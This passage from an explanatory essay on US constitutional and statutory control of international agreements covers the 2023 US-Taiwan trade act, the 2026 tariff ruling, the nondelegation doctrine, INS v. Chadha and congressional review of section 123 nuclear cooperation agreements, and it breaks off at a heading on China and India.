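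The *United States-Taiwan Initiative on 21st-Century Trade First Agreement Implementation Act* (2023) approves the agreement in one sentence, and most of the rest sets conditions. Before the agreement could enter into force, the President had to certify that Taiwan had taken the measures needed to comply with it. At least 30 days before certifying this, the President had to consult two committees and send them a report explaining the decision. Committee members then had 15 days to submit written questions, which the President had to answer. After the certification, the President had to wait 30 days before bringing the agreement into force. Within 180 days after it took effect, USTR had to report on how well it was working.

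The act also limits the agreement's effect inside the United States. If any provision conflicts with US law, US law prevails. Private parties cannot sue under the agreement, and only the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for violating it. Congress also specified that the agreement did not count as a free trade agreement for electric-car tax credits. The Treasury Department did count a 2023 minerals agreement with Japan as one, though Congress had never approved it.

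The agreement entered into force in December 2024, when USTR said it had sent Congress the required certification. That was sixteen months after Biden signed the act, so Congress's vote accounted for only a small part of the total delay.

Congress said its approval would make the agreement "durable". By Hathaway's reasoning, the gain was probably modest, because the act has no provision on withdrawal and the agreement came with no changes to domestic law that could outlast it.

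### Terms for the next agreement with Taiwan

The act gave Congress more say over later talks under the same initiative. It let members comment while the text could still change, and it required a new law before any further agreement could take effect. Biden raised constitutional concerns about several of these rules in his *Statement on Signing the United States-Taiwan Initiative on 21st-Century Trade First Agreement* (2023).

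| Rule for later agreements | Biden's response |
|---|---|
| Committees see US drafts before Taiwan does, and Taiwan's drafts within three days of their arrival | Objected to giving Congress texts during negotiations |
| Committees get a briefing and time to comment before USTR sends a text to Taiwan | Objected to making negotiators wait |
| Two senior committee members from different parties can together delay a US draft by 15 business days | Said this violated the Supreme Court's ruling on legislative vetoes |
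| Certain members of Congress and people they designate can join the US delegation and get daily briefings | Objected to requiring their inclusion |
| The President publishes the final text at least 60 days before entering into the agreement | No objection |
| Congress passes a law expressly approving the agreement | No objection |

Biden said he would treat the disputed rules as nonbinding where they interfered with his constitutional power to negotiate. This may have made little difference in practice, because a USTR official said the office expected to be able to follow the rules. But his objections reveal a weakness in Congress's position, because he challenged its attempts to influence the next text during the talks, when changes would be easiest to make. He did not challenge its right to vote on that text. USTR was still negotiating a second agreement when the first took effect.

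### The reciprocal trade agreements of 2025 and 2026

President Trump's second administration did not ask Congress to approve the trade deals it announced with the United Kingdom in May 2025 and the European Union in July. It had raised tariffs on most imports that year and offered individual countries lower rates in exchange for concessions. The British document promised specific benefits, including a quota of 100,000 cars at a 10 percent tariff, but said it was not legally binding. The European Union likewise described its deal as a political agreement without legal force. Trump began carrying out the British deal by executive order.

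Other deals were binding agreements. USTR announced one with Taiwan on February 12, 2026, in *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). It covers tariffs, regulatory barriers, investment and purchases of American goods. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), it can enter into force only after both sides complete their internal procedures, which in Taiwan include a legislative vote.

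The American procedure is less clear. A law firm's briefing, *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia* (2026), reports that the administration considers approval by Congress unnecessary for these agreements and that many members disagree. The administration does not appear to have submitted any of them. The trade lawyer Barry Appleton writes in *Reciprocal in Name Only* that the administration did not ask Congress for new authority even after losing in court. Taiwan's negotiators could therefore warn that their legislature might reject a concession, but the Americans had given up that argument.

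The 2023 act may nevertheless require a vote on the Taiwan agreement. It covers any trade agreement "arising from or relating to" the two sides' 2022 negotiating mandate, which included farming and regulation. The new agreement covers both subjects too. The administration could respond that it negotiated the new agreement separately, as part of its tariff policy. But Jason Smith, chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, welcomed the agreement as building on a law his committee had passed, apparently the 2023 act. His remarks, in the committee's *Chairman Smith* (2026), make it harder to treat the two sets of talks as unrelated.

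The agreements were also vulnerable because of their legal basis. Many of the tariffs that Trump had agreed to reduce rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a national emergency statute. On February 20, eight days after the signing with Taiwan, the Supreme Court held that the statute does not authorize tariffs. The government stopped collecting the emergency tariffs four days later, although tariffs under some other statutes remained. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* notes that the emergency tariffs had been the basis for the rates other countries accepted. Those countries had made concessions partly to escape tariffs that the statute did not allow the President to impose. If Congress had approved the agreements and written the agreed rates into law, the rates would not have depended on the emergency statute, though members might have refused.

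A bill by Senator Ron Wyden would state that every binding trade agreement needs Congress's approval. The Senate Finance Committee's *One Pager on Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act* says the bill would also create a chief congressional trade representative for negotiations. That official could give members more influence before the text is final, but might face the same objection Biden raised to putting members of Congress on the delegation for the Taiwan talks.

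## What limits does the Constitution place on delegation and on congressional vetoes?

The Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) depended on how much of its tariff power Congress had given the President. The Constitution limits how much power Congress can delegate, but the Court has rarely enforced that limit, least of all in foreign affairs. It has been much stricter about how Congress can take power back. Since 1983, Congress has had to pass a new law to cancel a decision it authorized the President to make, and the President can veto that law.

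### The intelligible-principle test

The Constitution gives Congress all the lawmaking power of the federal government. The Supreme Court derived the nondelegation doctrine from this, under which Congress may not hand that power to anyone else. But no legislature can foresee every situation, so Congress has to leave some decisions to officials. The Court therefore asks whether the statute giving officials those decisions contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them.

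The early cases were about tariffs. The 1890 trade statute admitted sugar, coffee, tea, molasses and hides duty-free. It required the President to suspend this treatment for any country whose tariffs on American goods he found unequal and unreasonable, and it fixed the duties that would then apply. Importers argued in *Field v. Clark* (1892) that Congress had let the President make law. The Court disagreed, because Congress had written the rule and the President only determined whether the facts triggered it. In 1928 the Court upheld a looser statute, which directed the President to adjust tariffs until they equalized American and foreign production costs, and introduced the phrase "intelligible principle" in its decision.

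The Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) counts only two statutes that have failed the test, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas but gave him no guidance on when to do so.

The nondelegation doctrine seemed close to a revival in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had let the Attorney General decide whether a law on registering sex offenders applied to people convicted before it passed. The Court upheld the law, but four justices showed interest in a stricter test. The Court had a chance to adopt one six years later, when challengers attacked the fees that telephone companies pay to subsidize service for rural and poor customers. Congress had set no maximum for the fees. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the Court upheld the program 6 to 3, holding that Congress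 had sufficiently guided the agency in charge.

The test still has some force. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the 2025 case that officials need more guidance when their actions will affect the entire national economy. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that all three main opinions stressed this link between guidance and the scope of the power, and suggests that lower courts may develop it further. A statute that let the President set any terms for agreements with sweeping economic effects would therefore be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than one on scientific exchanges.

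### Why foreign affairs get more leeway

In 1934 Congress let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. Roosevelt imposed one, and prosecutors charged an American company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had delegated too much power. The Court rejected that argument in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), a year after it struck down the two domestic statutes. It reasoned that Congress must often give the President discretion abroad that "would not be admissible were domestic affairs alone involved".

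Judges have given several reasons for this leniency. The President already has some constitutional power over foreign affairs, so a statute may simply add to it. Events abroad are hard to predict, which makes detailed instructions risky. Congress has also delegated broadly in this field since the 1790s, when it let George Washington impose trade embargoes.

The justices disagree about how far the leniency extends. In the tariff case, Justice Neil Gorsuch accepted it only where the President has independent power over the subject. He pointed out that the 1934 law covered only one class of goods and two countries, and that the President had to consult other American governments first. Justice Brett Kavanaugh would apply a more lenient standard to foreign affairs statutes generally. Justice Clarence Thomas went further, arguing that Congress can delegate its power over foreign trade without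 limit because importing goods is a privilege and not a right. Gorsuch replied that the Constitution lists the powers of Congress without separating those Congress may delegate from those it must keep.

Presidents have also cited *Curtiss-Wright* for the broader claim that they can act abroad without Congress. The Court has since backed away from some of the opinion's language. The Congressional Research Service points to *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Court insisted that Congress makes the law in foreign as well as domestic matters. Congress may be able to authorize agreements in very general terms, but the President still needs that authorization.

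Under these precedents, even the open-ended Foreign Assistance Act would probably survive a nondelegation challenge. Opponents of an agreement would usually do better to argue that the statute does not cover it.

### The major questions doctrine

Even where the nondelegation doctrine allows Congress to give a power away, courts use the **major questions doctrine** to decide whether it has done so. When the executive branch claims a power of great economic and political significance, it must show that Congress clearly granted that power. A vague phrase isn't enough, even if its dictionary meaning could cover the action.

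In 2023, for example, the Court rejected the Biden administration's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The administration had relied on a statute that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student loan rules during an emergency, but the Court held that Congress had not clearly authorized anything so large. It had used similar reasoning against a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and a plan to move electricity generation away from coal.

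All of these cases concerned domestic policy. The tariff case raised the question of whether the doctrine also applies when a President uses an old statute to deal with foreign governments.

### What the tariff ruling decided

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. At one point most Chinese goods faced a total rate of 145 percent. His lawyers conceded that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the tariffs were lawful only if the statute authorized them.

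Six justices held that the act does not authorize tariffs, and they agreed on several reasons. The act never mentions tariffs or duties, although Congress uses such words when it delegates tariff power, usually with limits on the rate or duration. The government could not name a statute in which the power to "regulate" included the power to tax. The act's power to "regulate" also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. In the act's almost fifty years, no earlier President had used it to impose a tariff. Kagan combined the act's nine verbs with its eleven kinds of transaction to get 99 possible powers, and found that none of the 98 besides the disputed one involved raising revenue.

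The six divided over whether they needed the major questions doctrine to reach this result.

| Justices | Does the act authorize tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies to tariffs, even in an emergency, and the government failed to meet it |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | It is unnecessary, because an ordinary reading of the act gives the same answer |
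| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It does not apply to foreign affairs, and the act is clear enough to satisfy it anyway |

The binding part of the decision is therefore fairly narrow. Chief Justice John Roberts had only three votes for applying the doctrine, and he did not decide how it would apply to other powers that affect foreign affairs. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not use it in a foreign affairs case, and called the question open.

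That count may help Presidents less than it seems to. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reject the doctrine, but they read a broad phrase narrowly after considering how Congress normally delegates tariffs. A President who relies on vague wording could therefore lose their votes even if those Justices apply no special rule for major questions.

### What it may mean for agreements

The Court did not rule on the validity of any international agreement, so we can only infer how its decision affects them. Much probably depends on what an agreement requires at home. If it commits the United States to tax imports or restrict private companies, the President will usually need a statute to do so, and the tariff ruling makes it less likely that a general phrase in a statute will be enough. An agreement to share scientific data relies more on the President's own power to conduct diplomacy. Gorsuch accepted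 that the major questions doctrine may have less force where the powers of Congress and the President overlap.

The age of a statute matters less than how officials have used it. Presidents have relied on the Foreign Assistance Act for aid agreements since the 1960s, so another aid agreement would be unremarkable. An agreement on a new subject with large domestic effects would look more like Trump's tariffs, because the President would be finding a major power in a law that nobody had read that way before.

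The ruling may also weaken the case for inferring authority from laws that merely encourage cooperation. Executive branch lawyers have relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the Iran claims case, but in 2026 six justices described that decision as exceedingly narrow. Opponents of an agreement could add that Congress can authorize agreements expressly and has often done so. The government could answer that Congress has accepted implied authority for decades, and that most agreements based on it are far less consequential than a tariff on every trading partner.

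These arguments matter only if someone can bring them to court. The plaintiffs in the tariff cases were small businesses and states that objected to the cost of the tariffs. If an agreement costs private parties nothing, there may never be a suitable plaintiff, however weak the agreement's legal basis.

### Legislative vetoes

Roberts also objected that under the government's reading of the emergency statute, once a President had declared an emergency and imposed tariffs, Congress could restrain him only with a veto-proof majority. But when Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, it kept the power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the President could not veto.

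This was a legislative veto, a device Congress first used in 1932. Congress attached one to the Lend-Lease Act in 1941 and wrote others into major laws on war powers, trade, arms exports and nuclear exports in the 1970s. Hathaway reports that a dissenting justice in 1983 listed 56 such provisions in fifteen major foreign affairs laws. Her own search of federal statutes in 2008 found 99 provisions marked as containing a legislative veto or having once contained one, and 42 of them had some international aspect.

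Congress used these vetoes sparingly, exercising them 125 times between 1932 and 1984. Only 35 of those votes rejected an agency's regulation, project or decision. Congress never vetoed an arms sale, but the threat of a veto led Presidents to reduce the number of weapons in some proposed sales or attach conditions to make them acceptable. Officials had a reason to consult members early, because a simple majority in each house could stop them.

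### *INS v. Chadha*

The case that ended this arrangement concerned a deportation, not an international agreement. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and the Attorney General suspended his deportation on grounds of hardship, as immigration law allowed. The same law let either house of Congress overrule such a decision. The House of Representatives did so, and Chadha challenged its vote.

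In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), seven Supreme Court justices ruled for Chadha. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, first concluded that the House had legislated, because its vote changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. The vote required Chadha to leave the country, where he could otherwise have stayed.

To make law under the Constitution, both houses of Congress must pass the same measure, a requirement called **bicameralism**, and then present it to the President. Burger found only four exceptions that let one house act alone with legal force. The House can impeach officials, and the Senate can try them, confirm appointments and consent to treaties. Because the framers had written these exceptions explicitly, he would not infer others.

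The House vetoed the suspension of Chadha's deportation without the Senate's approval and without presenting the veto to the President, so it failed both constitutional requirements. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but does not go to the President, so Congress could not save its vetoes by having both houses vote.

Justice Byron White dissented. He thought Congress needed the veto to keep some control over the broad powers it had delegated, and that without it Congress would have to either write impossibly detailed laws or give up control.

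### Why the President kept the power

After striking down the veto, the Court had to decide whether the Attorney General would keep the power to suspend deportations, which the veto was meant to check. It found the veto **severable**, meaning that the Court could remove it and leave the rest of the statute in force. If the Court had struck down both, the Attorney General would have lost that power, and Congress could have decided afresh whether to grant it.

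Burger gave three reasons. Congress had included a clause preserving the rest of the immigration statute if a court struck down any part of it. Before delegating the power, Congress had passed private bills to help individual immigrants, and he doubted that it would have wanted to go back to doing so. The rest of the statute could also function fully without the veto.

Justice William Rehnquist, joined by White, dissented. He argued that Congress had never been willing to give the Attorney General this power without keeping a veto, so the Court was creating a statute that Congress would not have passed. This objection is especially strong for laws in which members had accepted a broad delegation because they could easily reverse its results. Severability depends on the particular statute, so the 1983 ruling did not determine whether every other delegation would survive without its veto. But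 where a delegation did survive, the executive branch had more freedom than Congress had voted to give it.

### Requiring a yes or a no

Congress could replace its lost vetoes with either later approval or review and disapproval by joint resolution. Both satisfy *Chadha*, but they give Congress very different amounts of power.

If Congress must pass a law to approve an agreement, either house can stop the agreement by doing nothing. This is a stronger power than the old one-house veto, which required a vote. If Congress must instead pass a law to block the agreement, the President can veto that law. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are then enough to save the agreement. Under the old procedure, bare majorities in both houses could have blocked it.

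Hathaway shows that Congress mostly left Presidents with broad authority after *Chadha*, although many experts had expected it to keep them on a "short leash" and authorize actions case by case. In 1984, for example, it changed a trade law so that only a joint resolution could override a President's refusal to protect a domestic industry from imports. It made the same change for most nuclear cooperation agreements in 1985 and for some arms agreements in 1986. In 2000, it deleted a provision of the Foreign Assistance Act that had let Congress end any assistance by concurrent resolution, but it left the President's authority in place.

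### Did *Chadha* move power to the President?

Hathaway argues that the ruling was "immensely consequential" for international agreements. Congress had delegated broadly because it expected to keep a veto, and the Court then struck down the veto. Officials were left with less reason to consult members informally. In her view, the joint resolutions that replaced many of the vetoes added nothing, because Congress could already override an agreement in domestic law by passing a later statute.

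A later statute can change American law, but the United States may still owe the other country what it promised. A waiting period gives Congress a chance to act before the country is bound, and expedited procedures can force a vote that party leaders would rather avoid. But neither overcomes a presidential veto, so Congress did lose power when it lost the legislative veto.

Hathaway attributes much of Congress's loss of control over international agreements to Congress itself, not only to the Court. She notes that *Chadha* did not affect later approval, because an approving law passes both houses and goes to the President. Congress could have required such a law wherever it had once had a veto. It continued to vote on free trade agreements, and in 1985 it required an approving law for some nuclear agreements.

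She says this happened partly because few members noticed it. Congress amended one statute at a time, and the amendments seemed technical because it had seldom used its vetoes. A divided Congress also could not have voted on nearly three hundred executive agreements a year.

But Congress had options between voting on every agreement and on almost none. It could have required approval only for agreements above a certain cost or on certain subjects. It could also have put expiry dates on the broadest authorizations, as it had with Roosevelt's tariff powers in 1934.

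The timing also limits how much *Chadha* can explain. Executive agreements multiplied after the Second World War, decades before the ruling, and the State Department was reporting only two to three hundred a year when Hathaway wrote. The ruling made existing delegations harder to control, but it didn't produce a surge in agreements.

Congress also had more freedom in some cases than in others. It could write an approval requirement into a new statute, or demand one when the President needed Congress to renew an expiring power, but the President could veto any change to a permanent delegation. Gorsuch made this point in the tariff case when he warned that "retrieving a lost power is no easy business". Kavanaugh was more optimistic, arguing that Congress can use its control of spending and citing a 1973 law that cut off money for American combat in Indochina. Cutting off money works better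 against a war than against an agreement that costs little to carry out.

Congress therefore has the most leverage before it first grants a power, when the President still needs its votes.

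## How does the review of nuclear cooperation agreements under section 123 work?

Congress used this leverage when it set the rules for nuclear exports. An American company cannot sell a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel abroad unless the United States has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the buyer's country. Lawyers call these 123 agreements, after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs them. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* listed 26 in force in July 2025. They covered 50 countries, Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

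Section 123 combines all three forms of approval. Congress has fixed in advance what an agreement must contain, and the executive branch negotiates one with each partner. The text then goes to Congress, which has 90 days to stop it. If the President has exempted the agreement from a required term, it cannot take effect until Congress approves it by law.

Congress has a good reason to act twice. Fixed criteria set the same minimum terms for every country, but the danger of nuclear exports also depends on the buyer. Terms that are fine for Norway might be reckless for a government that wants nuclear weapons. Members can judge that only when they know which country has signed and on what terms.

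### What an agreement must contain

The text of section 123 in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* lists nine criteria. Several of them refer to safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. In plain words, they are:

1. The partner keeps safeguards on what it receives, and on nuclear material made with it, even after the agreement ends.
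2. A partner without nuclear weapons accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that have nothing to do with the United States.
3. The partner does not use what it receives for nuclear explosives, for research on them or for any other military purpose.
4. The United States can demand its exports back if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement.
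5. The partner does not pass on what it receives without American consent.
6. The partner keeps nuclear material physically secure.
7. The partner does not enrich or reprocess the material without American approval.
8. The partner stores plutonium and other material usable in weapons only at sites the United States has approved.
9. If the partner builds a facility or makes nuclear material with sensitive American technology, all of these conditions apply to that too.

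The rules on safeguarding all peaceful activities and returning exports do not apply to the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. That is why China and Russia can have ordinary 123 agreements.

The list is much more specific than anything in the Foreign Assistance Act, but most of it dates from 1978, and it omits some terms that experts now want. It does not ban enrichment, which concentrates the type of uranium that reactors and bombs use, or reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. The United Arab Emirates gave up both on its territory in its 2009 agreement, and a State Department spokesman called this "the gold standard". Kerr and Nikitin (2026) note in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer, that the Obama administration decided in 2013 not to demand the same of every country.

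Section 123 also doesn't require an Additional Protocol, a further agreement with the IAEA that helps inspectors investigate sites a government has not declared. In 2019 Congress made it harder to conclude a new agreement with a country that has no Additional Protocol. The President must first report on how the agreement would serve national security and not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, then wait 90 days before starting the review. The Trump administration was the first to use this procedure, for a proposed agreement with Saudi Arabia, according to Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. By contrast, an agreement that doesn't meet all nine criteria must win a vote in both houses.

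### Negotiation and assessment

The State Department negotiates the agreement. The Energy Department gives technical help and must agree to the result, and both departments consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports. Since 2008 the President has had to keep two committees, Foreign Relations in the Senate and Foreign Affairs in the House, "fully and currently informed" about the talks. With most executive agreements, members of Congress can expect little more than a phone call from a State Department lawyer. The 2008 rule entitles the committees to information, but it does not mention drafts or give them time to comment.

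When the text of the agreement is ready, the Secretary of State prepares a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement. In it, the Secretary must assess whether the agreement meets each of the nine criteria and whether its safeguards are adequate to keep American help from being used in a weapons program. The main statement is unclassified, and an annex summarizes the relevant intelligence.

Until the late 1990s, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was separate from the State Department, wrote the assessment. Congress gave the job to the Secretary of State when it abolished the agency, so the department that negotiates an agreement now also assesses it. The two committees can also ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy and Defense Departments for their views, which those agencies must provide promptly.

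The President then decides whether to approve the agreement. To approve it, the President must determine in writing that carrying it out will promote the "common defense and security" and will not put them at unreasonable risk.

### Counting to 90

The President first sends the agreement's text and the assessment to the two committees and consults them for at least 30 days about whether the agreement meets the act's requirements. The President then submits the agreement to Congress for another 60 days, with the written determination and the classified annex. An agreement limited to small research reactors still requires the consultation, but a second 30-day wait before the committees, which they can shorten, replaces the 60 days.

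In practice, Presidents send everything at the start, and the two periods run one after the other. Beth (2008), in *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement with Russia*, a procedural study for the Congressional Research Service, points out that the statute seems to expect the President to consult the committees before approving an agreement, so the consultation may be pointless if the approval arrives on the first day.

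The act measures both periods in **days of continuous session**. Every calendar day counts, including weekends, except days when either house is on a break of more than three days. If a Congress adjourns for good before the count is complete, a new count starts when the next Congress meets.

President George W. Bush submitted an agreement with Russia on May 13, 2008. Beth traced the count as follows:

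| Date in 2008 | Event | Day of the review |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | Last day before the House's Memorial Day recess | 9 |
| June 3 | House returns | 10 |
| June 23 | Consultation period ends | 30 |
| June 26 | Last day before the House's Independence Day recess | 33 |
| July 8 | House returns | 34 |
| August 1 | Last day before the summer recess | 58 |
| September 8 | House returns | 59 |
| October 9 | Projected end of the review, if neither house took another recess | 90 |

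Ninety calendar days would have ended on August 11, but the recesses would have stretched the review to 149 days. The extra time mattered because Russia went to war with Georgia that August. Bush withdrew the agreement from review on September 8, the day the count resumed.

Congress can also make the review period end sooner by holding pro forma sessions during a recess. These are brief meetings, usually with no business, that keep the count of days running as long as neither house is away for more than three days. In the summer recess of 2008, the Senate held such sessions but the House did not, so the count stopped. If both houses had held them throughout August, the 90 days could have ended on September 2, before members returned to work.

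The rules for counting days confused even officials. John Rood, an acting under secretary of state, told a House committee in 2008 that each house kept its own count and included only the days on which it met. Beth concluded that the statute instead sets a single count for Congress as a whole, and that a day can count even when neither house meets.

If a Congress ends before the review is complete, the agreement must be reviewed again in the next Congress. House leaders planned to adjourn for the year on September 26, which would have been day 77, so the agreement would have needed a new review in 2009. The act does not make clear whether that review would have taken the full 90 days or only the last 60, though Rood expected the full period. In 2016, Congress avoided this problem for a renewed agreement with Norway by passing a law that approved it before the review period ended.

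Recesses still make it hard to predict when an agreement will take effect. President Trump submitted the Saudi agreement on August 24, 2026, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), and the 90th calendar day after that was November 22. But *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, projected that the agreement would enter into force in December.

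### Getting a vote

During the 60-day period, the two committees must hold hearings and recommend whether to approve the agreement. Beth found no way for other members to enforce the hearing requirement on the floor. The Arms Control Association complained in an issue brief of November 30, 2026, that Congress had held no public hearings on the Saudi agreement.

Members can get a vote more easily under section 130 of the act (reprinted in the House Manual's *Statutory Legislative Procedures*). It requires party or committee leaders to introduce a joint resolution in each house when the 60-day period begins. The resolution is one sentence stating that Congress "does" or "does not" favor the agreement. A committee that has not reported the resolution after 45 days loses control of it.

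Any senator can then move to take up the resolution, and the Senate cannot debate that motion. Senators can debate the resolution itself for at most ten hours and cannot amend it. Opponents of the agreement therefore need only a simple majority to pass the resolution, and they can seek a vote even when the other party controls the Senate. Zengerle (2026) reported in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* that two Democrats expected a vote in December, while Republicans still held the majority.

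The House procedure is much weaker. Section 130 allows but does not require the House Rules Committee to propose similar terms for debate, so House leaders can usually prevent a vote by doing nothing. The House also counts the 45 days in legislative days, normally the days on which it meets, while the Senate counts calendar days. Beth estimated that the House committee could have kept the resolution on the Russian agreement until October 14, five days after the agreement might have taken effect.

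Senate leaders can also make it harder for opponents to get a resolution of disapproval out of committee. In 2008 they arranged for the automatic Senate resolution on the Russian agreement to be one of approval, which would have had no legal effect if passed because the agreement did not need approval. But the act provides for removing "the joint resolution" from a committee, and Beth thought the Senate would apply that to only one resolution per agreement. If so, once the approval resolution had left the committee, opponents could not have used the 45-day rule to remove a resolution of disapproval.

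Congress also has little time, because a resolution of disapproval has to become law before the review ends. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the resolution. If Congress presents it with fewer than 11 days left, the President can wait until the agreement takes effect.

Suppose that leaders introduce the resolution on day 31, the committee does nothing and Congress takes no recess. The resolution then reaches the Senate floor around day 76. Congress would have to present it to the President by day 79 to leave 11 days in the review, so both houses would have about three days to pass it. If the President took the full ten days to veto it, Congress would have to override the veto on the last day of the review.

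Opponents therefore need the committee to act early or a recess to stop the 90-day count while the Senate's 45 days continue. A member can also introduce a resolution before day 31, as one House member did the day after Bush submitted the Russian agreement. Beth thought this resolution would also qualify for the special procedures.

### When the President exempts an agreement

The President can exempt an agreement from any of the nine criteria after finding that the requirement would be "seriously prejudicial" to American nonproliferation goals or would otherwise endanger national security. An exempted agreement cannot take effect unless Congress approves it, whereas an agreement that meets all nine criteria takes effect if Congress does nothing.

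| | Agreement that meets all nine criteria | Agreement that the President exempts from a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Action by Congress that decides the outcome | A joint resolution of disapproval becomes law during the 60 days | A joint resolution of approval becomes law |
| If Congress does nothing | The agreement can take effect | The agreement cannot take effect |
| Votes the President needs | Enough in one house to sustain a veto | A majority in both houses |

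An agreement that departs from the criteria is therefore harder to get through Congress. The Senate's special procedures also apply to a resolution of approval, so the President does not need 60 votes there. But the weak House procedure now works against the President, because House leaders can stop the agreement by never scheduling a vote.

This threat probably also helps during negotiations. If another government asks to drop one of the nine terms, American officials can truthfully answer that the whole agreement would need a vote in Congress. They cannot make the same argument for a ban on enrichment, because an agreement without one can still meet every criterion.

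Kerr and Nikitin classify every agreement now in force as non-exempted. The agreement with India comes closest to an exception. Congress passed a special law in 2006 that allowed the President to waive some of the act's requirements for it, but the agreement still could not take effect until Congress passed another law approving it.

It is hard to tell how much the approval requirement contributed to this record. Presidents may have kept to the criteria to avoid a vote, or because they would have insisted on the same terms anyway. The President also decides whether an agreement needs an exemption, and some criteria, such as the promise of "adequate" physical security, leave room for argument. If members of Congress think an agreement doesn't meet the criteria but the President disagrees, section 123 gives them only the ordinary remedy, a resolution of disapproval that the President can veto.

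### From a waiting period to a required vote

The original section 123, from 1954, was much simpler. The partner had to give guarantees about security, military use and transfers to others. The text then went to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for 30 days. In 1958 Congress added a separate procedure, with a 60-day wait, for agreements on military cooperation, and in 1974 it extended this procedure to agreements covering large reactors. The 1974 amendments also required the Joint Committee to report a concurrent resolution for or against each of these agreements and set deadlines for a vote in both houses.

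The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 expanded the list of guarantees to the present nine criteria. The additions included safeguards on all of a partner's peaceful nuclear activities and American approval for reprocessing. The act also let the President exempt agreements from criteria. At the time, both exempted and ordinary agreements could take effect after 60 days unless both houses passed a concurrent resolution against them, which the President could not veto.

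*INS v. Chadha* ended that safeguard in 1983. In July 1985 Congress switched to a joint resolution of disapproval for ordinary agreements and required exempted ones to be approved by law.

The 1985 amendments therefore made it harder for Congress to stop agreements that follow its terms and easier to stop those that don't. Before *Chadha*, Congress had to pass a resolution to stop an exempted agreement, but since 1985 either house has been able to stop one by not voting to approve it. The amendments also added the 30-day consultation, the committee hearings and the requirement that the assessment examine each criterion.

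### After the agreement takes effect

A 123 agreement permits nuclear trade but does not guarantee it. Each significant export still needs a license or other authorization. Before licensing an export, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks conditions such as safeguards and physical security, which overlap with the nine criteria. The executive branch must also judge that the export will not harm American security.

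If the commission concludes that an export fails the statutory conditions, the President can overrule it by executive order. The act then gives Congress 60 days of continuous session to block the export by concurrent resolution, but the House Manual warns that *Chadha* affects this provision. Congress has never replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, so opponents would have to pass an ordinary law to be sure of stopping the export.

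Some later decisions need what the act calls a **subsequent arrangement**. For example, a partner that has promised not to reprocess American-supplied fuel without approval may later ask for that approval. The Energy Secretary must publish a notice with a finding that the arrangement will not harm American security, then wait at least 15 days. For reprocessing, the Secretary must also send the two committees a report and normally wait 15 days of continuous session. This period is too short for the special procedures that apply to a 123 agreement, so Congress has little chance to act on the report.

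The original agreement can also settle such questions for decades. The 1988 agreement with Japan came with 30 years of American consent to sending used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. Until then, the two governments had made separate arrangements for these transfers. Members of Congress who objected to the policy had to oppose the whole agreement, and Congress did not block it. Congress kept more control over reprocessing under the agreement with India. A 2010 arrangement on reprocessing could take effect only after 30 days in which Congress could disapprove it by joint resolution, which Congress did not do.

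The act also requires the United States to stop nuclear exports in some cases, such as when the President finds that a partner without recognized nuclear weapons has tested a device or seriously violated its safeguards. The President can waive the cutoff on national security grounds, and the waiver takes effect after 60 days of continuous session unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it.

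Not all nuclear cooperation depends on a 123 agreement. Under another section of the act, the Energy Secretary can authorize companies to share reactor designs, train foreign operators and provide other technical services. The Commerce Department controls exports of equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Blocking a 123 agreement keeps American reactors and fuel out of the partner country, but some American expertise may still get there.

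## What has congressional review of nuclear agreements changed?

Congress has never stopped a 123 agreement by voting against it. In 1988, the Senate rejected a resolution of disapproval for an agreement with Japan. Congress came closer to stopping a single export in 1980, when President Carter overruled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and approved a shipment of uranium fuel to India's Tarapur reactors. The law at that time required both houses to object. The House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipment, but the Senate let it go ahead by two votes.

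Despite this record, the reviews may still have an effect, because a President may change, delay or withdraw an agreement to avoid a fight with Congress. Congress seems to have had some influence on at least four agreements in this way.

### Conditions on China and India

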